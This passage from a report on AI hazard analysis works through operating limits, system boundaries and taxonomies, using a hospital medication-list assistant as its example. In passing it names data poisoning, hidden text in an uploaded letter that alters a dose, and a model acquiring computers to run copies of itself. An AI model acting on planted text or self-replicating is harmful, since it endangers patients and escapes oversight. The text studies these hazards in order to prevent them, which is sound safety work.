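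Khlaaf proposed extending the idea to AI in general. Most assessments of algorithms, in Khlaaf's view, examine a system's general properties without considering its operating conditions, although a car that is safe on a clear highway may be unsafe in a city. Khlaaf replaces the road categories with five others:

- **Application:** the field of use, such as human health, law or finance.
- **Users and agents:** the people who use, build or own the system, those whose data it processes, those who label its training data and those who check its output.
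- **Vector:** the part or interface through which harm could arise or spread, such as the training data, the source code or the screen.
- **Protected characteristics:** race, age, disability, language and others on which people may face discrimination.
- **Assets:** what the organisation needs to protect, including data, equipment, money and staff.

Once assessors have chosen an application, they go through every category and subcategory, including those that don't seem risky, and look for hazards that arise from combinations. They enter each hazard as a row in a table. One of Khlaaf's examples is a classifier that looks for skin cancer in images:

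| Field | Entry for the skin cancer classifier |
|---|---|
| Hazard source | System design: model training |
| Hazard | The training data doesn't properly identify or represent some groups |
| Trigger event | Someone uses the classifier on non-white skin |
| Application | Human health |
| Users and agents | End user |
| Vector | Training data |
| Protected characteristic | Race |
| Assets | Data |
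| Potential effects | The classifier is more likely to miss a cancer or label it benign |
| Hazard risk index | 2B, a code that combines severity and likelihood |

The "race" field prompts analysts to ask whether accuracy differs between groups, which an overall figure can conceal. If 95% of the cancers in a test set are on light skin, and a classifier misses 5% of those and half of the others, its overall miss rate is only about 7%, which might look acceptable. The trigger event then links the gap in the training data to a particular patient in a particular clinic.

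The example also has weaknesses. If a doctor operates the classifier, Khlaaf's subcategory "model subject" fits the patient better than "end user". The row lists only data as an asset, so the patient's health appears only under the effects. More importantly, the row doesn't contain an operating limit of the kind Thorn and colleagues describe. Khlaaf's categories help a team find hazards, but the team still has to write the limit, such as "use only on skin tones for which the classifier has met its accuracy target". Software could enforce this limit by refusing other images, but patients with darker skin would then go without the service, which is itself a loss if the list includes worse care for some groups. The developer could avoid both inaccurate results and lost access by collecting better training data.

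Even a well-written domain can't describe every case. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation, so tests have to cover the essential scenarios. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) says that domains written by experts become harder to construct as systems grow more complex, and proposes deriving them from data, which can show how conditions depend on one another. The hospital's records might show that patients on fifteen medicines often have failing kidneys too, while an expert might have listed the two conditions separately. But past records can't show a use that begins next year, so the hospital would still need people to think about misuse.

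### The problem of general-purpose models

Khlaaf argues that a general-purpose model needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use, likening this to aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and no standard method exists for certifying a "generic" vehicle for every purpose. On this view, insisting on evaluating a model for all conceivable tasks first would be unproductive.

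A developer has to decide whether to release a model before most of its uses exist. *Road Vehicles*, an ISO standard, defines the domain of a car that can drive itself anywhere as unlimited, and a general-purpose model's domain is almost as open. McDermid and colleagues describe how hard it is to analyse even a simple component without knowing its use. One of them advised on an electric motor that a carmaker might fit to every wheel, to the rear wheels only, or to the front wheels and the rear axle. Analysing all the possible arrangements was more complex than analysing an actual design. This supports Khlaaf's view that nobody can do a full hazard analysis of a model in advance.

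Developers mostly make this decision by testing capabilities. McDermid and colleagues call this "upstream" safety, and they call the safety of a system in use "downstream" safety. They point out that a capability isn't a hazard in the downstream sense. A model that can acquire computers to run more copies of itself might use them to draw cats or to search for signs of cancer. But some dangers, such as help with making a biological weapon, don't depend on any particular customer's system, and assessing each approved use would miss them. The developer is also better placed to find faults that affect many customers. If a model confuses two drugs with similar names, every hospital that uses it may make the same error, but each hospital sees only a few cases.

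*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) accepts capabilities as a reasonable starting point but objects that the same developer then chooses the risk categories, sets the thresholds and decides whether its own safeguards are sufficient. Separate assessments by deployers would provide some check, but only for the uses those deployers know about.

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) would assign each task to whoever has the information and ability to do it. Model developers would identify foreseeable uses and misuses and pass on what other companies and auditors need to know. Companies that build or deploy applications would define the specific context of use and manage its risks. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) adds that some products, such as coding assistants, can be much more capable than the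 models inside them. The provider of such a product should take some responsibility for testing it, and the model developer should explain the limits of its own tests. The hospital, for instance, would need to know whether anyone had tested the model on scanned letters.

Hsu and colleagues propose this kind of division for banks whose employees build their own agents on a shared platform, as 20,000 employees do at BNY. They say a single profile for the whole platform would be "too broad to bind anything", so the platform's profile would guarantee only containment, such as a maximum level of autonomy and no access to unauthorised data. Each agent would have its own profile that relied on these guarantees, and if any were breached, every agent's profile would be void. The proposal is still a draft, and it would be harder to apply to models, because a developer can't guarantee that its model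 will never leave out a medicine in the way that software can block an agent from opening a file.

Experts and laws assign responsibility differently. The 272 experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave general-purpose AI developers a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all of 24 risks. That rating combined obligation, capability and causal influence, so it doesn't show who is best placed to find a particular hazard. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found risk assessment provisions in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions, but fewer than a third of the provisions applied to the model before release. A hospital therefore can't assume that the law has required someone else to assess the model first.

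### The hospital assistant inside two boundaries

The hospital's team could draw its first boundary around the model alone, which takes the text of a patient's record and letters and produces a draft list of medicines. It could then run the model on a thousand past records, compare the drafts with lists written by experienced pharmacists, and count the missing medicines and wrong doses. A second boundary would also include the record system, the screen and the pharmacist.

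| Loss | Hazards visible around the model alone | Further hazards visible around the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| A patient dies or is injured | The draft omits or changes a medicine that was in the input | The record arrives incomplete; the screen cuts off a long list; the pharmacist approves a draft without checking it |
| Someone learns private information | None, if each test uses the correct patient's record | The record system adds part of another patient's record |
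| Some groups get worse care | The model makes more errors with translated letters | Some doctors send letters on paper, which never reach the assistant |
| Patients stay longer than they need to | None | The record system stops working and staff have no other way to prepare lists |
| Staff take the blame for errors they couldn't see | None | The screen shows the draft without the letters it came from |

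Three of the five losses are visible only within the wider boundary. The narrower boundary shows some of the hazards that lead to the other two, but seeing only some may be worse than seeing none if managers take a good test result to mean that the assistant is safe.

The two boundaries can lead to opposite conclusions about the same change. Suppose a new model halves the omission rate assumed earlier, to one draft in two hundred. The pharmacists notice the improvement, check less carefully and begin to miss one omission in five instead of one in twenty. A faulty list now reaches a patient about once every five days, twice as often as before, although tests of the model alone would show an improvement. Delegates at the MHRA workshop raised this possibility when discussing TORTUS and called it a "reliance bias paradox".

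A practical rule is to include everything the hospital can change and everything its safeguards depend on. Widening the boundary further to include the family doctor's software, the local pharmacy and the patient's kitchen would make the analysis unmanageable. The team can instead record what it assumes about the rest, for example that the family doctor's letter lists every medicine the patient takes. If a patient also takes aspirin bought without a prescription, that assumption is false, and the team has to decide whether the assistant should ask about non-prescription medicines.

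## What a hazard taxonomy should cover

Once a team has a system boundary and a list of losses, it can start looking for hazards. Published taxonomies can guide the search, but they vary greatly in what they cover. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) compared 74 AI risk frameworks against a list of 24 types of risk. The average framework included eight of them, and the broadest included 20. A hospital that carefully followed one framework could still miss entire types of risk.

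A taxonomy needs to classify every hazard on seven dimensions: its source, the stage of the system's life at which it arises, whether anyone intended it, what the system can do and connect to, who could be harmed, how the harm could spread, and what type of harm it is.

### Sources and life-cycle stages

A team that knows the source of a hazard knows where to fix it. Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hazard Management*, discuss self-driving cars that detect light-skinned pedestrians more reliably than dark-skinned ones. The cause may be too few dark-skinned people in the training data, or a design decision such as evaluating the model with a measure that ignores differences between groups. Collecting more data would help in the first case but might do little in the second.

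Hazards can also come from the supporting software and hardware, the interface, the operator, the organisation and outside actors. Leone de Castris mentions network failures and memory loss, as well as the skills and attention span of the people who supervise a system. An interface can create a hazard by displaying a guess as confidently as a fact, and an organisation can do so by rewarding staff only for speed. Outside actors may plant false examples in the training data (data poisoning).

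Some taxonomies merge several of these sources. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) reports that IBM's risk atlas sorts risks by whether they originate in training data, inference (running the trained model), output, agents or "non-technical" causes. A tired operator and a badly run organisation would presumably both count as non-technical, although they need very different remedies.

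Schnitzer and colleagues divide a system's life into five stages: scoping, data collection and preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment, and monitoring and maintenance. People can be harmed during training and testing as well as after deployment. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* that workers who label data may have to look at harmful model outputs. A company could also expose patients' records while assembling a training set. But most lists concentrate on systems already in use. Of the risks Slattery and colleagues collected, 62% arise after deployment and 13% before it, while the rest span both periods or have no clear timing.

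A stage label can be ambiguous. Biased data, for example, enters a system during data collection but harms people after release. Schnitzer and colleagues use the label to show when a team should deal with a hazard, while Slattery and colleagues use it to record when a risk occurs. Labeling hazards by when to act is more useful for safety work because it shows the earliest chance to remove the source.

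### Intent, capabilities and connections

Many taxonomies separate accidents from deliberate misuse. In Slattery and colleagues' database, 35% of the risks are intentional, 35% are unintentional and the rest are unclear. Analysts can easily overlook hazards that arise when a system does exactly what its specification requires. Suppose the hospital's managers specify that every medication list must fit on one page, and the assistant complies by leaving out creams and inhalers. Nobody has misused the assistant and no component has failed, so a search for misuse and malfunctions would miss the hazard.

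*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) makes a related distinction between incompetence, where a system fails at something people want, and competence, where it succeeds at something they don't want. Accuracy tests reveal incompetence fairly well, but a competent system may pass all of them and still do harm.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) adds "inappropriate deployments", in which an organisation releases an immature system or users misunderstand its limits. It also mentions speech-to-text tools for medical consultations that inserted made-up treatments into patients' records. A hospital that bought such a tool without testing it would need to change how it buys software.

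A system's abilities and its access to other systems also affect which hazards are possible. Wisakanto and colleagues distinguish capabilities, specialist knowledge and affordances, and recommend examining them together. In their example, a system with advanced logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a computer system could plan a sophisticated attack that it couldn't plan without all three.

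Connections between AI systems need separate attention, but only 7% of the frameworks in Slattery and colleagues' review cover them. Suppose the hospital assistant wrongly adds a heart drug to a patient's medication list. The family doctor's own AI tool summarises the list, and the doctor sends the summary to the hospital in a letter when the patient is next admitted. The assistant then finds the drug in both the old list and the doctor's letter, so the error looks independently confirmed.

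### Exposure, spread and type of harm

The people who could be harmed include users, people described in a system's output and people who have nothing to do with the system. If the assistant often repeats courses of antibiotics that should have ended, resistant bacteria may spread to people who have never visited the hospital. The taxonomy should also prompt a team to look for groups who are more susceptible to harm or get worse results. Weidinger and colleagues surveyed existing safety tests in 2023 and found that several tests for discrimination covered only binary gender or skin colour. They also found gaps for disability, age, religion, nationality and social class. Age and disability would be especially important for the hospital.

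*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) calls this dimension "reach". A risk has internalised reach if its consequences mostly affect people directly involved in the activity, and external reach if they spill over to others. These labels can be hard to apply. Chin classifies the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as internalised, although most victims of a released pathogen would have had no part in releasing it. Naming the groups who could be harmed would be clearer than labelling the risk's reach.

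Harm can add up through repetition. Weidinger and colleagues note that some effects are too small to detect in individual interactions but become noticeable across a society. If the assistant leaves an unnecessary sleeping pill on one list in a hundred, a pharmacist may never notice a pattern, but 730 patients a year would go home from one hospital with the pills. If a hundred similar hospitals used the same model, 73,000 patients a year would.

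Harm can also spread through a chain of consequences. Chin distinguishes first-order effects, such as mass unemployment caused by automation, from second-order effects, such as the political instability that might follow. On a smaller scale, pharmacists who no longer write medication lists may lose the skill, which would matter when the assistant stops working.

The last dimension, type of harm, links each hazard to the list of losses. Golpayegani and colleagues describe a taxonomy with nine main categories of harm and 69 subcategories, extending a taxonomy that a public repository uses to label AI incidents. An organisation also needs to separate harm to itself from harm to other people. Leone de Castris lists financial, reputational and legal damage as the internal harms, and warns that a company concerned only with these may overlook the harm from a product that makes money and works well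 but is addictive.

### How four taxonomies divide the field

Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind use three layers of testing (capability, human interaction and systemic), each covering more of a system's surroundings. For false information, a capability test measures how often a model gets facts wrong, a human interaction test checks whether people believe the errors, and a systemic test checks for effects on things like trust in the media. A capability test wouldn't reveal the missing blood thinner, but a trial with working pharmacists might show that they approve incomplete drafts. The survey found that most safety tests were at the capability layer.

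The MIT AI Risk Repository, which Slattery and colleagues maintain, is by far the largest collection. Its *Repository Update* (2025) reports that it grew from about 770 risk categories in August 2024 to more than 1,700 in December 2025. The latest count is 1,725 entries from 74 frameworks, but there are fewer distinct risks because many frameworks list the same ones. The 2025 version of *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 5% of the 1,612 entries at that time, or roughly 80, concerned loss of privacy.

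The repository has two taxonomies because the researchers couldn't fit everything into one. As the earlier paper explains, some frameworks classify causes, with categories such as "diffusion of responsibility", while others list narrower hazards or harms, such as "noisy training data". The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether they did so intentionally, and whether the risk occurred before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy has seven domains, including discrimination, privacy, misuse, human-computer interaction and system failures. These domains divide into the 24 types used to compare the frameworks.

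The missing blood thinner would probably be an unintentional risk after deployment, in the subdomain "lack of capability or robustness". It could also belong under "overreliance and unsafe use" because the pharmacist trusts the draft. The researchers haven't tested whether outsiders would classify new risks consistently.

Schnitzer and colleagues' list of 24 "AI hazards" is much shorter and more practical. They define these hazards as root causes, so most would count as hazard sources in this report. Each has three labels. The first, its life-cycle stage, shows when to treat it. The second, its level, shows who should treat it. This is mainly the developer if the problem is in the AI software, or a wider group if it affects the whole application. The third, its "mode", shows how to treat it. Teams can measure technical problems such as overfitting, in which a model adapts too closely to its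 training data. Socio-technical problems, such as discriminatory data, also require a judgement about values. For procedural problems, such as a poor choice of model, the developer writes down the reasons for the decision and a colleague reviews them.

The list covers a system's surroundings less thoroughly. Only five of the 24 entries concern the whole application, and the other 19 concern the AI software. The closest match for the missing blood thinner is "operational data issues", meaning that data in real use differs from the test data. Schnitzer and colleagues compiled the list for an industrial project with a neural network and describe it as a first version.

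Wisakanto and colleagues start with the characteristics of a system and work towards the harms. Their taxonomy narrows over five levels, from four main categories (capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances and impact domains) to individual hazards. PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* sets out the top three levels but doesn't yet include examples of individual hazards. Assessors can also work backwards from an impact. For the blood thinner, they could start with the assistant's access to records or with injury to a patient's body. The broader method includes a way to score risks.

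| Dimension | Weidinger and colleagues | MIT repository | Schnitzer and colleagues | Wisakanto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Model, its users or the wider system | Human, AI or other | 24 root causes, mostly in data and models | Capabilities, knowledge and affordances |
| Life-cycle stage | No category | Before deployment, after deployment or other | Five stages | No category |
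| Intent | "Malicious use" is one of six harm areas | Intentional, unintentional or other | No category | A separate analysis of competence and incompetence |
| Capabilities and connections | Capability layer | Subdomains for dangerous capabilities and multi-agent risks | Degree of automation | Two of the four main categories |
| Who could come to harm | Human interaction and systemic layers | Mentioned in some subdomains | No category | Individuals, society and the biosphere |
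| Spread | Systemic layer | Mentioned in some subdomains | No category | "Speed and scale", plus step-by-step pathways |
| Type of harm | Six areas | Seven domains, which also contain sources | No category | 18 impact domains |

None of the four covers all seven dimensions well. A hospital could take life-cycle stages and treatment labels from Schnitzer and colleagues, questions about access from Wisakanto and colleagues, and types of harm from the MIT repository.

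### Lists that mix sources, events and harms

A team that borrows from several taxonomies has to check whether each entry describes a source, a hazard, an event or a harm. A table in Leone de Castris lists risk sources and hazards in separate columns. The hazards column includes inaccurate outputs, which are hazards in the sense used here, but it also includes data theft (an event), lack of accountability (better described as a source), and damage to health and safety (a harm).

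Larger taxonomies have the same problem. "Malicious use", one of Weidinger and colleagues' six areas of harm, describes what somebody does with a system, not the damage that results. The current MIT list, in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, includes "environmental harm" alongside "governance failure" and "competitive dynamics". Competition between developers is a source of harm, because it can push them to release unsafe systems. Slattery and colleagues discarded 87 of the entries they had collected because these didn't fit their definition of a risk. One was "governance - regulation", with no explanation of how regulation was a risk.

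Mixed categories do little harm in a library that people browse for ideas, but in a hazard log they can make one case look like several risks. If the hospital's log lists "unreliable records connection", "missing medicines" and "damage to health" as separate risks, all three could describe the single case of the missing blood thinner.

The team would have difficulty rating these entries. With the error rates assumed earlier, the assistant omits a needed medicine from two drafts a day, and the worst result is death. If the team rates "missing medicines" by combining that frequency with that severity, it treats the hazard as if it caused two deaths a day. But a faulty list gets past the pharmacist only about once every ten days. If one such list in 500 led to a death, the hospital could expect about one death every 14 years, which is still serious but calls for a different response.

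Mixed entries also make it hard to see what a safeguard has achieved. After engineers repair the records connection, managers might close all three entries, although the model can still miss medicines in handwritten letters. Or they might close only the first and report that two of the three risks remain untreated. Either way, the hospital couldn't tell from the entries which causes of a missing medicine remain.

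### Rules for designing a taxonomy

Putting only one kind of thing at each level fixes a mixed list. Chin does this by describing each catastrophic risk as a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological and similar weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a dangerous agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Golpayegani and colleagues take a more formal approach. Their machine-readable model links uses of AI to their risks, and a separate vocabulary supplies the terms to fill it in.

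A hospital can get most of the benefit by writing each entry in the form "Because of [source], [hazard]; then [event], and [harm]." The blood thinner entry would read, "Because of a failed records connection, the list leaves out a blood thinner; then the patient stops taking it, and has a stroke." If a category could fill more than one gap, the team should split it.

This rule allows a hazard to fit into more than one category. Slattery and colleagues observe that many taxonomies accept overlapping categories to cover more, while others are simpler but leave things out. Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately allow overlap because hazards interact. The hospital could file the missing blood thinner under both "software" and "operator", since the connection failed and the pharmacist didn't notice. It should give the hazard a single number in the log so that nobody counts it twice.

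Categories should also help a team find hazards. "Poor model design choices", one of Schnitzer and colleagues' entries, could describe almost any fault after someone has found it, but it gives little help in finding one. A question such as "What happens if a letter is handwritten, two years old or about another patient?" gives the team specific cases to test. Wisakanto and colleagues offer a general technique called bottleneck analysis, in which assessors imagine one characteristic of a system at its highest plausible level, keep everything else the same, and ask what new harm becomes possible. If the hospital assistant could text patients, for example, a wrong dose might reach someone at night before a pharmacist had seen it.

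A taxonomy can become too detailed to use. In *Measuring What Matters*, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) recommend keeping a fine distinction only if it leads to different treatment. Their employer, Singapore's government technology agency, separates discriminatory language from hate speech because the first might lead to a warning and the second to an immediate ban. By this standard, some of Chin's distinctions are less useful than others. Chin lists different measures for intentional and unintentional risks, but none specific to single-agent risks, internalised risks or first-order effects.

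Hazards that differ in severity don't always need separate categories. The same safeguard might prevent the assistant from omitting a blood thinner or a vitamin tablet, so the two omissions can share a category even though omitting the blood thinner is far more dangerous. The team can record that difference when it rates the risk.

Finally, a taxonomy needs a place for hazards that don't fit its other categories. When Slattery and colleagues coded risks by whether a human or an AI caused them, about a fifth went into "other", in some cases because the risk arose from the interaction between the two. Wisakanto and colleagues treat the hazards at the lowest level of their taxonomy as examples, and expect assessors to add their own. The hospital might discover that patients photograph their lists and ask a public chatbot to explain them. If no category fits, the team should still record the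 hazard, name someone to investigate it, and change the taxonomy if similar cases accumulate.

### The dispute over breadth

Experts disagree about how much a taxonomy should cover. Goh and colleagues argue for a short list of concrete, present-day harms, with definitions that follow existing laws and standards where possible. They think concerns such as existential risk are relevant to long-term governance but give developers little practical guidance today. A chatbot that gives unqualified medical advice, by contrast, can immediately hurt a user and cause serious problems for its owner.

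The agency's own taxonomy has three main categories: undesirable content, specialised advice and political content. The agency turned it into 1,600 basic test prompts and 33,600 harder ones, then used them to test two public chatbots. The tests revealed problems that developers could address before release. This is good evidence that a short taxonomy can lead to action, though the agency didn't compare it with a broader one. The categories suit chatbots better than other products. All three concern what a chatbot says, and the tests often treat a refusal to answer as a safe result, even though a hospital assistant that refused to draft medication lists would be useless.

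Wisakanto and colleagues argue for broad assessments. They say that many assessments concentrate on familiar, measurable problems and assume that harms are rare, obvious and easy to patch once noticed. Such assessments can miss harms that build up across society, arise from combinations of abilities or have never happened before. They accept that a broad assessment examines each hazard in less depth, and prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. They also expect highly capable systems to cause greater harm by succeeding at the wrong things than by failing, a forecast that a team can't confirm from past incidents.

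The dispute reflects a wider division between AI ethics, which has mostly studied injustice and tangible harms, and AI safety, which has mostly tried to anticipate risks from new capabilities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, analysed 3,555 papers from the two fields and classified 95.4% as disengaged from the tensions between them. A paper could get the lowest engagement score just by never mentioning the other field, so the result is better evidence of little contact than of hostility. The fields do share some concerns, including transparency and weak governance. A taxonomy that draws on only one field is likely to miss the hazards that field overlooks.

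Both sides have a point, but they are partly discussing different tasks. Laws and incident records are good guides to harms that have already occurred often enough for someone to respond, but not to rare disasters, however carefully they are applied. But a hospital can do very little with an entry such as "AI pursues its own goals", and a long list of such entries could distract it from its records connection. Goh and colleagues themselves suggest starting from broad sources, including the MIT repository, then narrowing the list to fit the organisation.

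The best approach is to search broadly and then choose a shorter list of hazards to test and treat. In the method Schnitzer and colleagues describe, the team starts with the full list, selects the entries relevant to the current life-cycle stage, and asks domain experts and data scientists which ones matter for the application. The team must document its reason for every exclusion.

Schnitzer and colleagues' case study also shows why the reasons for excluding a hazard need checking. The system it examines detects dangerous electrical faults in power grids. They excluded discriminatory data bias because the system uses only measurements of voltage and current. But under another heading, they note that grids differ between locations and that the system may not perform equally well everywhere. If it missed more faults in poorer districts, people there would face a higher risk of fire, even though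 the data include nothing about income. A reviewer can challenge the reason for the exclusion because it is on record.

Some hazards should stay on the list even though the organisation can't treat them. The hospital can't assess whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon, but it can ask the developer for its assessment and record the answer. It can also report errors that might be occurring in other hospitals.

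### A coverage checklist for the hospital assistant

The checklist below applies the seven dimensions to the hospital assistant, with extra rows for rare disasters and unclassified hazards.

| Dimension | Question | What the team might find |
|---|---|---|
| Source: data | Do different records name the same drug differently? | The list contains one drug twice, under its brand name and its generic name |
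| Source: model | Which instructions might the model misread? | A weekly dose becomes a daily dose |
| Source: software | What if another system fails or sends only part of its data? | The list omits a blood thinner |
| Source: interface | Can staff act without seeing all the information? | The approval button works before the pharmacist has scrolled to the end |
| Source: operator | When would a careful person make a mistake? | A pharmacist near the end of a long shift approves a draft unread |
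| Source: organisation | Which necessary job belongs to nobody? | The assistant doesn't recognise new drugs because nobody updates its drug dictionary |
| Source: outside actor | Who can put text or data into the system? | Hidden text in an uploaded letter changes a dose |
| Stage: before use | What could go wrong in training or testing? | Copies of real patient records remain on a supplier's test server |
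| Stage: during use | What could change without a new assessment? | The supplier replaces the model and the hospital continues with an untested version |
| Intent: misuse | Who might benefit from a wrong answer? | A patient alters a letter to get more opioids |
| Intent: working as specified | What could go wrong if every instruction were followed exactly? | The one-page limit removes creams and inhalers |
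| Capabilities and connections | What can the assistant reach, and what can reach it? | An earlier error returns in a letter from another AI system and looks like confirmation |
| Who could come to harm: patients | Who gets worse results or would suffer more from an error? | Lists for patients with learning disabilities leave out instructions for their carers |
| Who could come to harm: others | Who could be affected without using the list? | A breastfeeding mother's list includes a drug that is unsafe for her baby |
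| Spread: accumulation | Which small errors would matter if they happened thousands of times? | Unnecessary sleeping pills stay on lists |
| Spread: rare disasters | Could one fault reach many people before anyone noticed? | A faulty update swaps two drugs on every list in every hospital that uses the model |
| Type of harm | Does at least one hazard lead to each loss on the hospital's list? | Nothing so far would lengthen a hospital stay; on a second search, the team finds that one unreadable letter can block a whole draft |
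| Unclassified | What has the team noticed that fits nowhere else? | Patients ask a public chatbot to explain their lists |

Unlike the other rows, the row for type of harm lets the team check the results of its search against the five losses that the hospital listed earlier. If a loss has no hazard beside it, the system may be unable to cause that loss, but more often the team hasn't looked in the right place. The team should answer every row, even if the answer is "none found", and note who answered and what they examined. A blank row could mean either that the team found nothing or that it ran out of time.

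## Checking a hazard taxonomy for gaps

A team can complete a hazard checklist without knowing whether it covers the right hazards. To look for gaps, the team can sort real incidents into the taxonomy's categories, compare the taxonomy with lists from other sources, check whether two people classify the same cases the same way, and have two teams search for hazards separately.

### Sorting incidents and counting the leftovers

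Two public databases supply many of the incidents for this check. Contributors submit news articles and other reports to the AI Incident Database, and human editors review them. The OECD's monitor uses language models to pick out relevant news stories. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 14,530 incidents and hazards in the OECD's monitor.

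A team can check a taxonomy for gaps by sorting incidents into its categories and looking at the ones that don't fit. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, sorted 1,331 incidents involving children. They started with harm categories from general taxonomies, then added types such as sexualisation and compulsive use after a trial round turned up cases that the existing types couldn't describe properly. In one case, pupils at a Spanish school used a commercial app to turn ordinary photographs of their classmates into fake nudes. The girls in the pictures had never used the app, so a taxonomy that covered only harm to users would have missed the harm to them.

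Some incidents can't be classified because the reports lack detail, and a new category wouldn't fix that. Jiao and colleagues had this problem with 112 of the incidents, or 8.4%, where the public reports didn't show what type of harm an individual child had suffered. If the hospital's team sorted 50 near misses involving medication lists, it might find that 44 fit the taxonomy, four have too little detail to classify, and two involve lists that staff printed after the patient had left. Only those two suggest that the taxonomy needs a new category.

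Even when a taxonomy leaves no cases unclassified, a category that collects far more cases than expected may be a sign that another category is missing. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort thousands of risks into the six harm areas of Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy, none of which covers a model that simply works badly. The language model put many risks of poor performance under "representation and toxicity", which received more than 62% of the total. When Rao and colleagues used the MIT taxonomy, which has a category for system failures, 37% of the risks went into that category.

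### Comparing lists from different sources

Rao and colleagues compared the risks that developers and researchers write about with the harms that reach the news. For the developers' view, they collected 461,181 model cards, which are documents describing a model and its limits, from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Only 64,116 cards had a section on risks, and in 52,983 of those the developer had left the template's request for details unanswered. From the rest, they compiled a catalogue of 2,863 distinct risks. They used the 967 risks then in the MIT AI Risk Repository for the researchers' view and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database for the harms in the news, and sorted all three sets into the repository's seven domains.

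Developers concentrated on problems they could test for. Discrimination and toxicity made up 44% of the risks they mentioned but 27% of the incidents, and system failures made up 37% of their risks but 24% of the incidents. The other five domains show how the researchers compare:

| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
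| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers overlook harms that depend on human behaviour, such as fraud with deepfakes. The evidence that they overlook malicious use is much stronger for developers than for researchers, whose share is only five percentage points below that of the incidents. But the developers' percentages partly reflect which text they copy most often, because the comparison counted every mention, including duplicates, and 96% of the risk sections were exact copies of others. The incident percentages partly reflect what journalists choose to cover.

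Rao and colleagues sorted all three sources into the same seven domains, so this kind of comparison can show that a group neglects a category, but not that the taxonomy lacks one. The hospital could still use it to decide where to search for hazards. If wrong doses make up half of the errors that pharmacists report but only a tenth of the engineers' list of hazards, the engineers should look harder for dosing hazards.

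Researchers can find new categories by building a second taxonomy without looking at the first. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) built one from Reddit posts. They collected 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and used a language model to pick out 575,000 about harm from AI. The model extracted short descriptions of the problems, such as "API token leaks", and merged similar ones. It then arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The computing for the whole project cost about $3,500.

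Two of the researchers compared the result with the 24 subdomains of the MIT taxonomy. The Reddit taxonomy fully covered 13 of them and partly covered eight. For example, it included cyberattacks but not weapons development, which the MIT taxonomy puts in the same subdomain. It missed AI welfare and rights, concentration of power, and environmental harm, because the few posts on these subjects were not enough for separate categories. Leaving out rarely mentioned subjects is reasonable in a survey of everyday complaints, but a hazard taxonomy built the same way would omit rare disasters.

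Rowe and colleagues also list four harms that they say the MIT taxonomy lacks: unfair pay algorithms for gig workers, the use of people's data for training without consent, the burden of premature AI adoption at work, and grief when a company withdraws or changes an AI companion. However, their own mapping places gig workers' pay and training data under existing MIT subdomains, so these two harms only divide MIT's categories more finely. Grief over AI companions is a better candidate for a real gap because it appears nowhere in the mapping. About 8,500 posts described it, with peaks in August 2025 and February 2026, when OpenAI withdrew the popular model GPT-4o.

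Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and American, and more than 70% of the posts concern harm to the writer. A hospital that relied on online complaints would learn little about patients in their eighties, who often take the most medicines. It could learn more from phone calls to the ward, family doctors' queries and the records of patients who had to come back.

### Measuring agreement between classifiers

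Counting the incidents in each category means little if two people would sort the same incident differently. To test this, two people classify the same cases without consulting each other. The percentage of matching answers can be misleading, because people often agree by chance, especially when a category rarely applies. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

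Here Pₒ is the proportion of cases on which the two people agree, and Pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses the category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two people labelled 300 records of how organisations and authorities had responded to AI incidents. They agreed on 97% of the records for the category "conflict of interest protections", mostly because both left it off 290 of them. Both applied it to one record, and only one person applied it to each of the other nine. Chance alone would have produced 96.4% agreement, so kappa was only 0.17. Kappa was 0.91 for interventions by courts and law enforcement, which are presumably easier to recognise.

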